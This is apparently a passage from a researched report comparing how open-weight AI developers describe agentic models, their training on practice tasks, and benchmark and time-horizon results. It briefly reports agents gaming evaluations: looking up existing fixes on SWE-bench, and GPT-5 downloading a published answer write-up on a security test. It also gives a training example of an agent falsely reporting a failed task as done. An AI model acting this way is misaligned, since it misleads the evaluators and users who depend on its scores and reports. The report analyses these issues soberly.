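Qwen is more restrained in the model card for the open weights. The card still lists the model's type as "Causal Language Model", as it did for Qwen3-Coder a year earlier. It credits the model with "stronger autonomous planning" and better handling of feedback, leading to "more reliable end-to-end task completion". This claim is about finishing assigned work and doesn't specify a number of days. The longest time limit Qwen gives for any test is 12 hours. Qwen ran many of the coding tests in Claude Code, so much of the evidence for the model's autonomy comes from tests run in Anthropic's harness.

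The card also shows that the downloadable model lacks some features Alibaba advertised. It handles only text, while Qwen3.8-Max, the version Alibaba hosts, has "more features", including vision and built-in tools. The launch announcement has a long section on visual work, including a test where the model rebuilt applications by using them, without access to the internet or their source code. The open model can't do the visual part of this work on its own, because it would need another program to describe the screen in words. This limits the software it can operate unattended.

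### DeepSeek's models, "built for agents"

DeepSeek focused on reasoning before it turned to agents. In its January 2025 post on R1, it describes people rather than the model as the ones who act, inviting them to "distill & commercialize freely" (distilling a model means training a smaller one on its outputs).

The headline of DeepSeek's August 2025 post on V3.1 describes the model as "our first step toward the agent era". This implies that the era has yet to begin and leaves open whether V3.1 is itself an agent. Below the headline, DeepSeek credits the model's "stronger agent skills" to post-training, the later stage in which a developer trains a model for particular kinds of work.

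It also announces two changes to its API, the service through which other programs use the model. The API now accepts requests in Anthropic's format, so a harness written for Claude can send its requests to DeepSeek instead. A strict mode, still in testing, keeps tool calls to the structure that the developer has declared.

In the headline of its December 2025 announcement, DeepSeek described V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale as "reasoning-first models built for agents". "Built for" suggests that the agent is something separate, which the model serves. The description is wrong for Speciale, which DeepSeek notes further down has "no tool-use" and so could not take part in the agent loop. It fits V3.2 better. V3.2 was DeepSeek's first model to combine reasoning with tool use, so it can reason about an error message before it requests the next command.

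DeepSeek was less upbeat in the accompanying technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025). The company writes that, as agents, open models show "a marked lag" behind proprietary ones in following instructions and in generalising to situations unlike those in training, which makes them less effective in real deployment. It also believes the overall gap between open and closed models is widening, and cites Moonshot and Qwen among the open developers.

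This seems to conflict with Qwen's claim, five months earlier, to have matched Claude Sonnet 4. They could both be true, because Anthropic had released stronger models by December, and a model can score well on familiar benchmarks while generalising badly. DeepSeek also had a reason to stress the problem, since it presents V3.2 as a remedy. But it claims only to have narrowed the gap and recommends V3.2 as a "cost-efficient alternative in agent scenarios", which suggests it was not trying to exaggerate the model's autonomy.

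### What DeepSeek calls an agent in the V4 post

DeepSeek's usage is clearest in its V4 Preview post of April 2026, where it writes that V4 is "seamlessly integrated with leading AI agents like Claude Code, OpenClaw & OpenCode". Here the agents are finished products made by others, and V4 is a component that works inside them. DeepSeek adds that the model is "already driving our in-house agentic coding", which makes it sound like an engine.

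The post is not entirely consistent, because DeepSeek also advertises the model's own "agent capabilities". The phrase probably means that the model is well suited for use in an agent. The only example in that part of the post is a PDF that V4-Pro generated, and DeepSeek doesn't say how many steps this took or whether anybody intervened.

Readers may also take "integrated" to mean more cooperation than there was. V4 accepts requests in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's formats, so it can connect to many harnesses without help from their makers. In September, DeepSeek named OpenCode and Tencent's WorkBuddy as "official partners", but did not list Claude Code.

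If the agent is Claude Code, DeepSeek supplies only the model, though it trained the model specifically for this use.

At the end of the post, DeepSeek says it is advancing towards its "ultimate goal of AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In principle, such a system could answer any question and still act only when asked. DeepSeek does not define AGI here or say how much independence it would have.

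The sentence is part of a sign-off, next to a reminder to trust only DeepSeek's official accounts, so it is weak evidence about V4. It is better evidence that DeepSeek did not see components as its final product, even though it was selling one for other people's agents.

DeepSeek says in its launch post that V4-Pro rivals "the world's top closed-source models", but its paper on V4 is more modest. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, quotes the paper's estimate that the model trails the best models by about three to six months.

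### From V4-Pro to "wish-driven programming"

By the summer of 2026, DeepSeek was describing agent work as routine. For the full release of V4-Pro on 13 August, DeepSeek (2026) offered three levels of reasoning effort: low for simple tasks, high for "daily Agent workflows" and max for complex tasks. The company also promised "major Agent upgrades" and one-click setup for Codex, OpenAI's harness.

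In its September post on V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek (2026) discusses agents mainly in terms of cost. Costs build up because the harness resends the whole, growing prompt in every round. If each round adds 1,000 tokens, the harness has sent about 5 million tokens after 100 rounds, of which only 100,000 were new. A provider can cache its calculations for the repeated part and charge less for it, but the lower charges still add up. DeepSeek says that these charges often make up a large share of agent costs, and that V4.1-Flash needs a quarter as much fast memory for the cache as the previous generation.

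DeepSeek makes no claim here about how independently the model works. But a cheaper loop lets users run an agent for longer on the same budget, so the change could still increase autonomy in practice.

In October, DeepSeek (2026) released an updated version under the bolder title "Wish-Driven Programming Made Real". A wish is less detailed than an instruction, so someone who wishes for a racing game leaves the model to choose the rules, graphics and code. The person still provides the goal, and "wish-driven" implies that the person's wish drives the work. DeepSeek's examples include a 3D model of the Forbidden City and a recreation of the video game *Portal 2*. It does not publish the prompts, so readers can't tell whether the person typed one line or ten pages, or how often they asked for changes.

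### DeepSeek's own harness

In August 2026, DeepSeek also released the first version of its own harness, DeepSeek Harness. Its recruiters had already been using the formula *Model + Harness = Agent*. A page about one of the company's job advertisements takes the formula as its title and explains that everything except the model belongs to the harness. Gertler and colleagues use practically the same definition.

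DeepSeek's product page calls the model "the soul of an agent" and says the harness lets the agent understand its surroundings, use tools and "keep working in real-world settings". The word "soul" suggests that the model makes the agent what it is and can't be replaced, but the same page puts models first in a list of plugins that users can swap. Amplifying's *DeepSeek Harness*, an entry in an index of coding agents, lists Claude, GPT and Kimi among the models that work with the harness.

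The product's features are better evidence about autonomy than the metaphor. Amplifying lists scheduled tasks and "headless" operation, in which the program runs without a screen or a person at it. DeepSeek emphasises a log of everything the model sees, including tool calls and their results, that the harness can only add to. The log makes the work easier to check afterwards, but it does not stop a bad action while it is happening. The sandbox could stop one, but it is a plugin that the user can replace. DeepSeek therefore leaves much of the supervision to whoever sets the program up. The company reported 1.54 million daily users in early November.

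### The two companies compared

In its launch announcements, Alibaba calls the model an agent or says it acts as one. Its researchers distinguish the model from the framework when they describe experiments, where confusing the two would make the results unreliable. DeepSeek makes this distinction even in its advertising, most explicitly in the V4 post.

Their businesses may explain some of this. Until August 2026, DeepSeek had no harness of its own to sell alongside its models, so it made sense to praise other companies' agents and offer a cheap model to put in them. Once it had one, its language became more ambitious, with the "soul" in August, the "wish" in October, and Super-Agent at the end of that month. Alibaba had Qwen Code from the start and offered Qwen3.8-Max through QwenWork, its workplace agent platform. Customers choosing such a platform will want to know how much work it can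 take over.

Alibaba also claims far more independence for its models than DeepSeek does. In July 2025 it gave no figure for how long its models can work alone, but it later advertised 35 hours and then 16 days. DeepSeek published no comparable figure with any of its models. These differences in advertising are weak evidence of which models can work alone for longer. DeepSeek's V4-Pro might also run for days in a harness that never asks for approval. Finding out would require testing both companies' models in the same harness on the same long task.

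In their strongest claims, Alibaba and DeepSeek both describe a system that finds at least some of its own tasks after people have set its purpose, though the companies use different vocabulary. In Alibaba's 16-day project, Qwen3.8-Max apparently worked out from feedback and test results what to improve next. DeepSeek's Super-Agent finds bugs in a group chat that nobody has asked it to fix. Alibaba credits this ability to the model and announced it at the model's launch. DeepSeek credits it to the harness, so the company's model cards and launch posts don't mention it.

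## How does OpenAI describe gpt-oss, and do other Western developers write the same way?

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025, within a month of Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Coder. OpenAI described its models in milder terms than Moonshot or Alibaba used for theirs, presenting them as parts for agentic systems that other people would build. The French company Mistral describes its open models in much the same way. The language in Amazon's December 2026 launch post for Ergo is closer to Alibaba's.

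### Models for "agentic workflows"

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the models as "designed to be used within agentic workflows", which is its main claim about agents. "Agentic" describes the workflow here, and a developer puts the model into it. Moonshot had just promised K2's users that they would not have to write a workflow at all.

A workflow can be a fixed series of steps that a programmer wrote in advance, with the model filling in two or three of them, or an open loop like the one in the failing-test example. OpenAI's phrase therefore doesn't specify who chooses the steps, sets the goal or checks the result, and leaves those decisions to whoever builds the workflow.

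The model card contains almost the same sentence, but with "strong instruction following" where the launch post has "exceptional instruction following." "Strong" is easier to defend, since OpenAI also reports in the card that gpt-oss did worse than o4-mini, one of the company's closed models, at following an operator's instructions over a user's.

In the card's "Agentic Tool Use" section, OpenAI writes that it taught the models to use "different agentic tools", namely a web browser, a Python notebook and any functions a developer supplies. By "agentic", OpenAI presumably means that an agent would use these tools, since a browser doesn't make decisions. OpenAI supplies a basic harness for each tool and trained the models to work with or without the tools, depending on the system prompt, so the same weights can serve as a chatbot in one installation and as an agent in another.

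The card also discusses agents under a heading about "harmony", the text format developers must use for prompts. OpenAI writes that the format allows "advanced agentic features", such as letting the model make tool calls during its reasoning and show the user an outline of a longer plan. OpenAI mentioned tool calls during reasoning in a passage on formatting, whereas DeepSeek promoted the same ability four months later when it launched V3.2 as a model "built for agents". Showing the plan could help with supervision, because the user can object to it if the harness pauses for a reply.

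Harmony also ranks messages in case their instructions conflict. System messages come first, followed by the developer's, the user's, the model's own and finally tool output. The model ranks below all the people involved, which makes it fairly clear who sets the goal.

### Twenty-eight browsing calls for one question

OpenAI demonstrates browsing with a question about the model itself. A user tells gpt-oss-120b that details of its design have leaked online, and asks how many experts (sub-networks) it has per layer. The model reasons that it should look for the leaks, and runs a search. The results don't help, so it decides to search more widely. OpenAI then shortens the transcript with a note that the model calls the browsing tool "27 more times in sequence!" The model finds an article with the figures and answers that each of its 36 layers has 128 experts, four of them active for any token.

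The answer is right, since OpenAI lists the same numbers in a table higher up the page. The user set the goal and the model chose the steps, and nobody approves the searches in the shortened transcript. But the model was only reading web pages, so it needed little supervision.

The largest count Moonshot gave for K2 was 25 calls. OpenAI's run was slightly longer, but OpenAI promoted it less, commenting only that the model can chain together "10s of subsequent calls". The high count may not reflect well on the model, since a better searcher might have found the article on the third attempt. Most of the calls are missing from the transcript, so readers can't tell how many were useful.

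### Two meanings of "tool" in one post

Near the top of the launch post, OpenAI credits the models with "tool use like web search or Python code execution", where the tools are programs that the model calls. Near the end, under the heading "Why open models matter", it describes people around the world with "powerful, accessible tools in their hands". Here the tools are the models, and people use them.

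A second example is in the closing part, which says open models give developers "a wider range of tools" for research. Everywhere else in the post, "tools" means software that the model uses. OpenAI describes the model as a user of tools when explaining what the model can do, and as a tool when arguing that releasing the weights is good for the world. The closing part also mentions emerging markets and "democratic AI rails", and reads more like an appeal to governments than a product announcement.

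The post names OpenAI as its author, above a long list of contributors. Different people may have drafted the two passages, but the company published both under its own name on the same day. In OpenAI's case, at least, the agentic language and the tool framing come from the same source.

The browsing example fits both descriptions reasonably well, because a person asked a question and got an answer, as with a search engine. But nobody guided the 28 calls, and the phrase "in their hands" suggests a tool whose user guides each movement.

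### OpenAI's later open weights

OpenAI has released other open weights since then, but apparently none meant for agents. It retrained gpt-oss to make gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that classify content under a policy the user writes. The AI Track's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models for Online Harm Classification* dates that release to 29 October 2025. OpenAI's Privacy Filter followed on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It finds and masks personal details in text, such as names and bank account numbers. Both releases process supplied text and don't have to plan a series of actions.

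On a help page that also covers gpt-oss-safeguard, OpenAI recommends the original gpt-oss models for "general applications (chat, agents, etc.)", treating agents as one application among others. The release index on OpenAI's website lists nine announcements between 9 July and 4 November 2026, none for an open-weight model. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight models in which gpt-oss is OpenAI's only entry.

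OpenAI's description of gpt-oss as an open agentic model dates from August 2025, before Moonshot or Alibaba advertised runs lasting hours or days. Differences between it and the launch of Qwen3.8-Max may therefore reflect the year as well as the country. K2, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3.1 are fairer comparisons because their developers announced them in July and August 2025.

### Mistral, Meta and NVIDIA

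Mistral released the weights of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, at the end of October 2026. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company trained it for three more weeks after the preview. In its own post, Mistral says the model makes "sophisticated coding agents more economical to run at scale".

That phrase is a modest claim about autonomy. The customer owns the agents and decides their goals and supervision, and the model's contribution is to do the work with fewer tokens. Mistral reports that Large 4 used 47% fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3, a Chinese open model with about the same score on a coding index. DeepSeek had used a similar cost argument to promote V4.1-Flash the month before.

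Mistral comes closer to addressing who checks the work when it cites FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark from the company Cognition. Among other things, the benchmark assesses whether the maintainer of a code repository would accept "the agent's change", which implies that a person still decides what goes into the software.

Mistral used similar wording in earlier releases. In December 2025, it called its Mistral 3 models "agentic and adaptable", then told customers to "deploy" them for coding, document analysis or "tool-use workflows". In documentation from April 2026, Mistral describes Medium 3.5 more plainly as "optimized for agentic and coding use cases" (Mistral, 2026). This applies "agentic" to the use, much as OpenAI applied it to the workflow.

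Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 in April 2025. It now also releases models under the name Muse, including Muse Glimmer, which is small enough to run on a personal device. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, links to Meta's announcement, whose URL calls Muse Glimmer an "open agentic model". This phrase applies "agentic" to the model itself, as does Alibaba's "most agentic code model". The label is too short to show who sets the goal, chooses the steps or checks the work. On a personal device, the owner would probably have to do any checking.

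NVIDIA is hard to place in a comparison by country because it develops its own open models, the Nemotron family, and also publishes pages about other companies' models. Lambert uses Nemotron to illustrate the middle ground between open-weight and open-source, because NVIDIA publishes much of the training data but not all. The phrase "coherent goal-directed behavior" comes from NVIDIA's card for Kimi K2 Thinking. NVIDIA may have copied it from Moonshot's material, but an American company was evidently willing to publish bolder language about a Chinese model than OpenAI had used about gpt-oss.

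### Amazon's Ergo

Amazon (2026) makes a much stronger claim about autonomy than OpenAI or Mistral. It introduces Ergo as "an agentic reasoning model" that can "carry out long, multi-step tasks autonomously". It says Ergo explores the problem, verifies its own work and stops once the task is complete. This passage nearly answers all three questions, which promotional sentences rarely do. In Amazon's description, a person hands over the task, and Ergo chooses the steps, checks the result and decides when it has finished.

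Amazon says Ergo produced its demonstrations "from a single prompt with no human input", though a person wrote the prompt, as in Moonshot's single-prompt demonstrations. In one demonstration, Ergo wrote a browser chess game. Amazon publishes the 31-word prompt, which asks for a game against the computer and lists the rules to get right. Ergo added features the prompt did not mention, including highlighted legal moves, a scoresheet and several difficulty levels. Because the prompt is public, readers can see how much the person specified, which they can't do with DeepSeek's recreation of *Portal 2*.

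The chess game can also be tested objectively. Programmers count all the sequences of legal moves to a certain depth and compare the totals with known values, and Amazon reports that Ergo's program matched them exactly. Another demonstration, in which Ergo triaged a weekend's worth of customer support email, has no comparable test, so somebody would have to read the messages to know whether the urgent ones came first.

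"Long" may mean something quite different to Amazon than to Alibaba. On Amazon's in-house set of software tasks, Ergo took 14.3 minutes per task on average. Amazon also has a harder set called "Ultra Long Horizon", on which Ergo passed 20.5%. That was the best result among the open models it compared, but it means that Ergo failed about four in five of these tasks. (An average over a whole test is a more cautious figure than a company's longest successful run, so 14 minutes and Alibaba's 16 days are not directly comparable.)

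Amazon also writes that open weights put customers "in control of their AI", a few paragraphs before it advertises work with "no human input". Mistral similarly offers customers the power to "own, customize, and control their AI", and OpenAI's help page refers to "infrastructure you control". All three companies mean that customers can choose where the model runs and adapt it to their needs, so a bank could have complete control of this kind over an agent that nobody supervises.

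### Country, style or kind of document

Part of the difference between OpenAI's language and that of the Chinese companies comes from the type of document. Alibaba was more restrained in its model card for Qwen3.8-Max than in its launch announcement, so comparing OpenAI's card with Alibaba's announcement would exaggerate the contrast. But document type does not explain all of it, because OpenAI used practically the same sentence in its launch post and its model card, and Moonshot put "proactive autonomous execution" in a model card.

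Most of the remaining difference in 2025 seems to be stylistic. gpt-oss could reason between tool calls and made 28 in a row, so OpenAI could have written "it acts" with about as much justification as Moonshot. OpenAI also had a commercial reason for restraint. In the gpt-oss post, it tells customers who want built-in tools and easy integration that the models it hosts "remain the best option".

By 2026, developers also make different claims about how long their models have worked unattended. Moonshot advertised 48 hours and Alibaba 16 days, while Mistral promoted its coding gains in tokens and Amazon timed its software tasks in minutes. These claims would matter to anyone deciding how closely to supervise a model. However, DeepSeek gave no such figure either, so advertising long runs is specific to Moonshot and Alibaba rather than typical of Chinese releases.

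Chinese and Western developers' descriptions have other similarities. Amazon's "no human input" is close to Alibaba's "without human intervention", and Mistral and DeepSeek both promote their models as a cheaper way to run agents. Alibaba Cloud also called Qwen3-Coder "a valuable tool for global developers" at about the time OpenAI was preparing to put "powerful, accessible tools" in people's hands. Each group includes only a few companies, so one more launch post could change the pattern, as Amazon's did in December.

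## What training and test results stand behind the word "agentic"?

Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their models on tens of thousands of practice tasks and rewarded them for correct results. On some common tests of coding and tool use, the best open-weight models now come close to the best closed ones. Outside testers have found open models much less reliable on long jobs. Nobody outside the companies seems to have checked the claims that the models can work unattended for days.

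### How Moonshot taught K2 to use tools

The internet is full of text, but it contains few step-by-step records of someone operating software. Moonshot AI therefore manufactured its own. The technical report for K2 describes a process that goes roughly like this:

1. The team collected over 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generated more than 20,000 synthetic ones. For the synthetic tools, it began with broad categories, divided them into narrower uses, and wrote tools for each.
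2. It generated thousands of agents by combining different system prompts with different sets of tools.
3. It generated tasks for each agent, with a rubric that set out what counted as success and which patterns of tool use to expect.
4. The agent attempted the task. A language model played the user, with its own personality and way of talking, and a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator kept track of what earlier calls had changed, and sometimes returned errors or partial results.
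5. A judge model compared the attempt with the rubric, and the team kept only the attempts that met the criteria.

Suppose the task is to move a flight to the next day and update the traveller's calendar. If the simulated airline returns an error and the agent says the task is done, the judge should reject the attempt. If the agent instead finds another flight and updates the calendar, the attempt becomes training material. Moonshot produced tens of thousands of examples this way and trained K2 to imitate them.

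The judge is a weak point, because any failed attempt it accepts becomes an example K2 is trained to imitate. Moonshot also concedes that simulated tools are only partly realistic. For programming tasks, it added real sandboxes that ran the code and checked the result with a test suite.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, in which K2 made several attempts of its own at each task. Training compares the reward for each attempt, rᵢ, with the average reward for that task, r̄:

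score of attempt i = rᵢ − r̄

Say K2 tries to fix a bug eight times and passes the tests twice. Each pass earns a reward of 1 and each failure earns 0, so the average reward is 0.25. An attempt's score is its reward minus that average, which gives the two successes +0.75 and the six failures −0.25. Training then makes K2 more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and K2 learns nothing from the task. Moonshot therefore picked mathematics and logic problems of moderate difficulty.

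For software engineering, the team built tasks from GitHub issues and pull requests (proposed code changes), with unit tests to check the results. Its system could run more than 10,000 sandboxes at once. When an attempt ran very long, the system paused it and resumed it in the next round of training so it would not delay the others.

Moonshot also set a maximum answer length for each type of task and penalised K2 for exceeding it, so K2 learned to finish within the limit and got no reward for working longer than it needed to.

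### DeepSeek's 85,000 tasks

DeepSeek gives a more exact inventory in *DeepSeek-V3.2*. Its practice tasks for agents came in four groups.

| Kind of task | Number of tasks | Tools and environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real | Synthetic |
| Fixing code | 24,667 | Real | Taken from the internet |
| Solving problems by running code | 5,908 | Real | Taken from the internet |
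| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | Synthetic | Synthetic |

DeepSeek mentions "over 1,800 distinct environments" in its introduction, but these all belong to the general tasks, which make up about 5% of all the training tasks. Most tasks involved searching the web. None of the prompts came from DeepSeek's records of real user requests.

An automated agent produced the general tasks. It gathered data, for example about hotels and restaurants, and wrote functions to search it. Then it wrote a task, a solution and a program to check answers, and made the task harder step by step. One task was to plan a three-day trip from Hangzhou with no repeated city, hotel, attraction or restaurant, and with a limit on the second day's spending that depends on the price of the hotel. DeepSeek looked for tasks that are "hard to solve but easy to verify", and here finding a plan that fits takes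 a lot of searching, while checking one is quick. The program can check whether a restaurant is in the right city, but not whether the traveller would like it.

DeepSeek kept a general task only if the model solved it at least once in 100 tries, since the model would have learned nothing from a task it always failed. The remaining tasks were still difficult. On a random sample of 50, an earlier version of the model solved 12%, and the best closed model DeepSeek tried solved 62%.

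The code-repair tasks started from real bugs that programmers had already fixed. DeepSeek accepted a task only if the programmers' fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no passing tests.

DeepSeek trained separate specialist models for areas such as agentic coding and search, used their output to train V3.2, and then put V3.2 through a combined round of reinforcement learning. For agent tasks, fixed rules determined the reward from the outcome, with a penalty for length. Post-training used more than 10% as much compute as pre-training. DeepSeek thinks other open developers use too little compute for post-training, and gives that as one reason their models struggle with hard tasks.

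DeepSeek found that, despite the length penalty, V3.2 often checks its own work repeatedly, until the record of the job no longer fits in its context window of 128,000 tokens. This can make it fail long jobs, although developers usually advertise self-checking as a strength.

### Thinner accounts from Alibaba and OpenAI

In its launch post for Qwen3-Coder, Qwen describes "long-horizon" reinforcement learning, in which the model worked on real software tasks over many turns, using tools and responding to the results. The team built a system that could run 20,000 environments in parallel. For shorter coding problems, the team also looked for tasks that were hard to solve and easy to verify. DeepSeek used almost the same phrase a few months later. Qwen does not break down its tasks as DeepSeek does, so it is hard to tell how long the "long-horizon" ones were.

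OpenAI discloses even less about gpt-oss. According to the model card, OpenAI used reinforcement learning techniques similar to those for o3, one of its closed models, to teach gpt-oss to reason and use tools. It doesn't give the number of tasks or explain how it scored them.

Where the companies explain the reward, the model earns it by completing a task it did not choose. Sometimes a person wrote the task, as with GitHub issues, and often another model did. The model being trained decides on the steps. This supports the modest reading of "agentic", that a model is suited to working in the loop, and gives no reason to think the companies trained their models to set goals.

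### The developers' own scores

Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* describes agent evaluations as tests of whether a model can use tools over many rounds to solve complex problems. Open-weight developers often cite three of these tests.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bugs and feature requests from open-source projects. The model receives the code and a description of the problem, and must change the code so that a set of tests passes.

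In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line on jobs such as configuring a server or compiling an old program. Tests then check the machine's final state.

τ²-Bench simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a phone company. A language model plays the customer. The agent has to find out what the customer wants, follow the company's rules and make the right changes in its database. This makes τ²-Bench the only one of the three in which the agent has to deal with anyone while it works.

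The table shows scores from the developers' documents, with the best closed model in the same comparison in brackets.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench | τ²-Bench or successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 65.8% (Claude Sonnet 4: 72.7%) | 25.0%, original version (GPT-4.1: 30.3%) | 64.3% (Claude Opus 4: 66.3%) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | 73.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5: 77.2%) | 46.4%, version 2.0 (Gemini 3 Pro: 54.2%) | 80.3% (Gemini 3 Pro: 85.4%) |
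| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Not in the model card | 88.3%, version 2.1 (GPT-5.6 Sol: 88.8%) | 33.4%, τ³-Banking (GPT-5.6 Sol: 33.0%) |

(Moonshot's headline figure for K2 on τ²-Bench is 66.1%, which seems to give more weight to the categories with more tasks. The table uses a plain average of the three categories, as DeepSeek does.)

K2 scored about seven points below Claude Sonnet 4 on SWE-bench Verified, though the comparison is loose because Moonshot AI copied Anthropic's published figure instead of running Claude itself. In Moonshot's own table, K2 also trailed Claude Opus 4 on τ²-Bench and GPT-4.1 on ACEBench, another test of tool use, where K2 scored 76.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 80.1%. Moonshot still writes in its report that K2 substantially outperformed "all baselines" on both tests. In the abstract, it correctly claims only that K2 beat "most" of the other models.

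By December 2025, DeepSeek had passed Claude Sonnet 4's July score, but Anthropic had released a better model by then.

SWE-bench Verified has become less useful since then. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *AgentFloor*, cite a reanalysis in which OpenAI found flawed tests in 59.4% of the problems it audited. Agents can also cheat. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, points out that the bugs are real and in the past, and gives an example of looking up code as a way round the problem. (On a separate security test, it caught GPT-5 downloading somebody's write-up of the answer.)

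Moonshot AI reports results for K3 on a long list of newer tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, K3, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol all scored between 88% and 89%, so the test no longer distinguishes them much. On SWE-Marathon, which tests very long software projects, K3 had the highest score in Moonshot's comparison, at 42.0%. Claude Fable 5 scored 35.0%, possibly because it hit fallbacks on 35% of the tasks. K3 also had the highest score in the comparison on τ³-Banking, at about 33%. A company could accurately advertise any of these results as leading or near the top, so a buyer would also need to see the scores.

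*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot AI published and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Moonshot acknowledges in its launch post that K3 trails both models overall. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, adds that Moonshot ran every test at maximum effort, typically with many more tokens than the two closed models use, and expects K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks. The next release, K3.1 Pro, is still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

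### How much the harness matters

Each of these scores is for a model in a particular set-up. Moonshot AI tested the same K2 weights on SWE-bench Verified in three ways. The model scored 51.8% when it had to write a fix without running any tests, 65.8% when it could use a command line and an editor, and 71.6% when it made several attempts and another program chose the best.

The choice of harness can reverse a ranking. On the original Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, K2 led GPT-4.1 by 30.0% to 8.3% in Moonshot's own harness but trailed it by 25.0% to 30.3% in Terminus, the benchmark's standard harness.

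Ma and colleagues quote official WeaveBench results that show the same thing with newer models. Claude Opus 4.7 completed 41.2% of the tasks in Claude Code and 13.2% in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.5 completed 35.1% in Codex and 14.9% in Claude Code. Each model completed more than twice as many tasks in its own developer's harness as in the other.

DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 46.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the Claude Code harness and 39.3% in Terminus, where DeepSeek switched the model's reasoning off, as it advises users to do. DeepSeek explains why. V3.2 keeps its earlier reasoning while it waits for the result of a tool call, but discards it whenever the user sends a new message. Terminus passes tool results to the model as if the user had typed them, so V3.2 would lose its reasoning after every step and have to start again.

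Other results hardly change with the harness. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports scores between 72% and 74% on SWE-bench Verified across several harnesses. K3 scored 67.5% on DeepSWE, a similar test, in Moonshot's harness and 67.3% in a much simpler one. These models may now be so practiced at repairing code in a single repository that the harness adds little.

A company that downloads V3.2, puts it into Terminus and leaves reasoning on is using a combination that DeepSeek recommends against.

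### How long a task open models can finish

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. It has skilled professionals do a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs each model on the same tasks several times and fits a curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β determines how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon.

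In June 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 31 minutes for DeepSeek's R1-0528, an updated R1, and 5 minutes for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, released the previous September. OpenAI's closed model o3 reached 92 minutes. These figures are rough. The true value for R1-0528 could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 64 minutes, and METR spent only about a day per model trying to improve its performance. R1-0528 succeeded more reliably, four times in five, only on tasks that a person could do in less than four minutes.

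METR tested gpt-oss-120b that August and Kimi K2 Thinking in November. Moonshot advertised the Kimi model as able to make 200 to 300 tool calls without human interference. It probably could, but according to a contributor to the LessWrong discussion *How far behind are open models*, METR found that it succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 58 minutes and 80% of the time on tasks that take 15 minutes. That is about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025.

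METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that time horizons do not measure how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, but a slow agent could spend two days on work a person would finish in an afternoon. Moonshot's 48-hour chip design therefore does not show a 48-hour time horizon.

METR would also treat a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task. By that reasoning, K2.6's swarm did 100 short tasks when it wrote 100 résumés, however long the whole job took.

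The log on METR's page runs to May 2026 and lists no open-weight model after K2 Thinking, so there seems to be no comparable figure for K3 or Qwen3.8-Max. Such a figure might not be very informative anyway, since METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) says the capabilities it tracks are getting harder to measure.

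### Three looks at long tasks

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested 16 small open-weight models and GPT-5 on 30 tasks, in 16,542 scored runs. The tasks use eight simple tools and a made-up database, so they don't depend on websites that might change, and no model can have seen the answers before. The tasks are divided into six levels, from following an instruction without tools to planning under several constraints at once.

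The best open model, Google's 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, tied with GPT-5 overall at about 60%. It passed all its runs with a single tool call but none at the hardest level, where GPT-5 passed 10.2%. Karmakar and Chatterjee call this level "long-horizon planning", but it allows at most 10 steps, fewer than K2 took to plan the concert trip. The open models tested are also far smaller than the ones Moonshot and Alibaba advertise. The study finds cheap models good enough for many simple steps in routine work, but for these reasons it is weaker evidence about K3.

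*Staying on Task*, by NVIDIA researchers Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg (2026), tests how well models keep their place, one of the skills that long work requires. Models had to do something easy to every line of a long list, such as adding a few numbers or sorting some codes. The list and answer together ranged from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Averaged over seven open-weight models, accuracy fell by 62.8% from the shortest lists to the longest.

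DeepSeek V4 Flash did best, getting 91% of the items right at the shortest length and 55% at the longest. At the longest length, it completed 41 of 240 documents without any error, Qwen3.5-122B completed 11, and most of the models completed none. When sorting codes, the models often produced a correctly sorted line of the wrong codes, which suggests that they could follow the instruction but failed to keep track of their position in the document.

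The models had their reasoning switched off, and a real agent could have written a short program to do the sorting, so the test probably exaggerates how badly an agent would do. Still, it gives some support to Moonshot's argument for swarms, that a single agent loses detail as its context fills up. Willette and colleagues recommend splitting long work into small pieces and saving the intermediate results.

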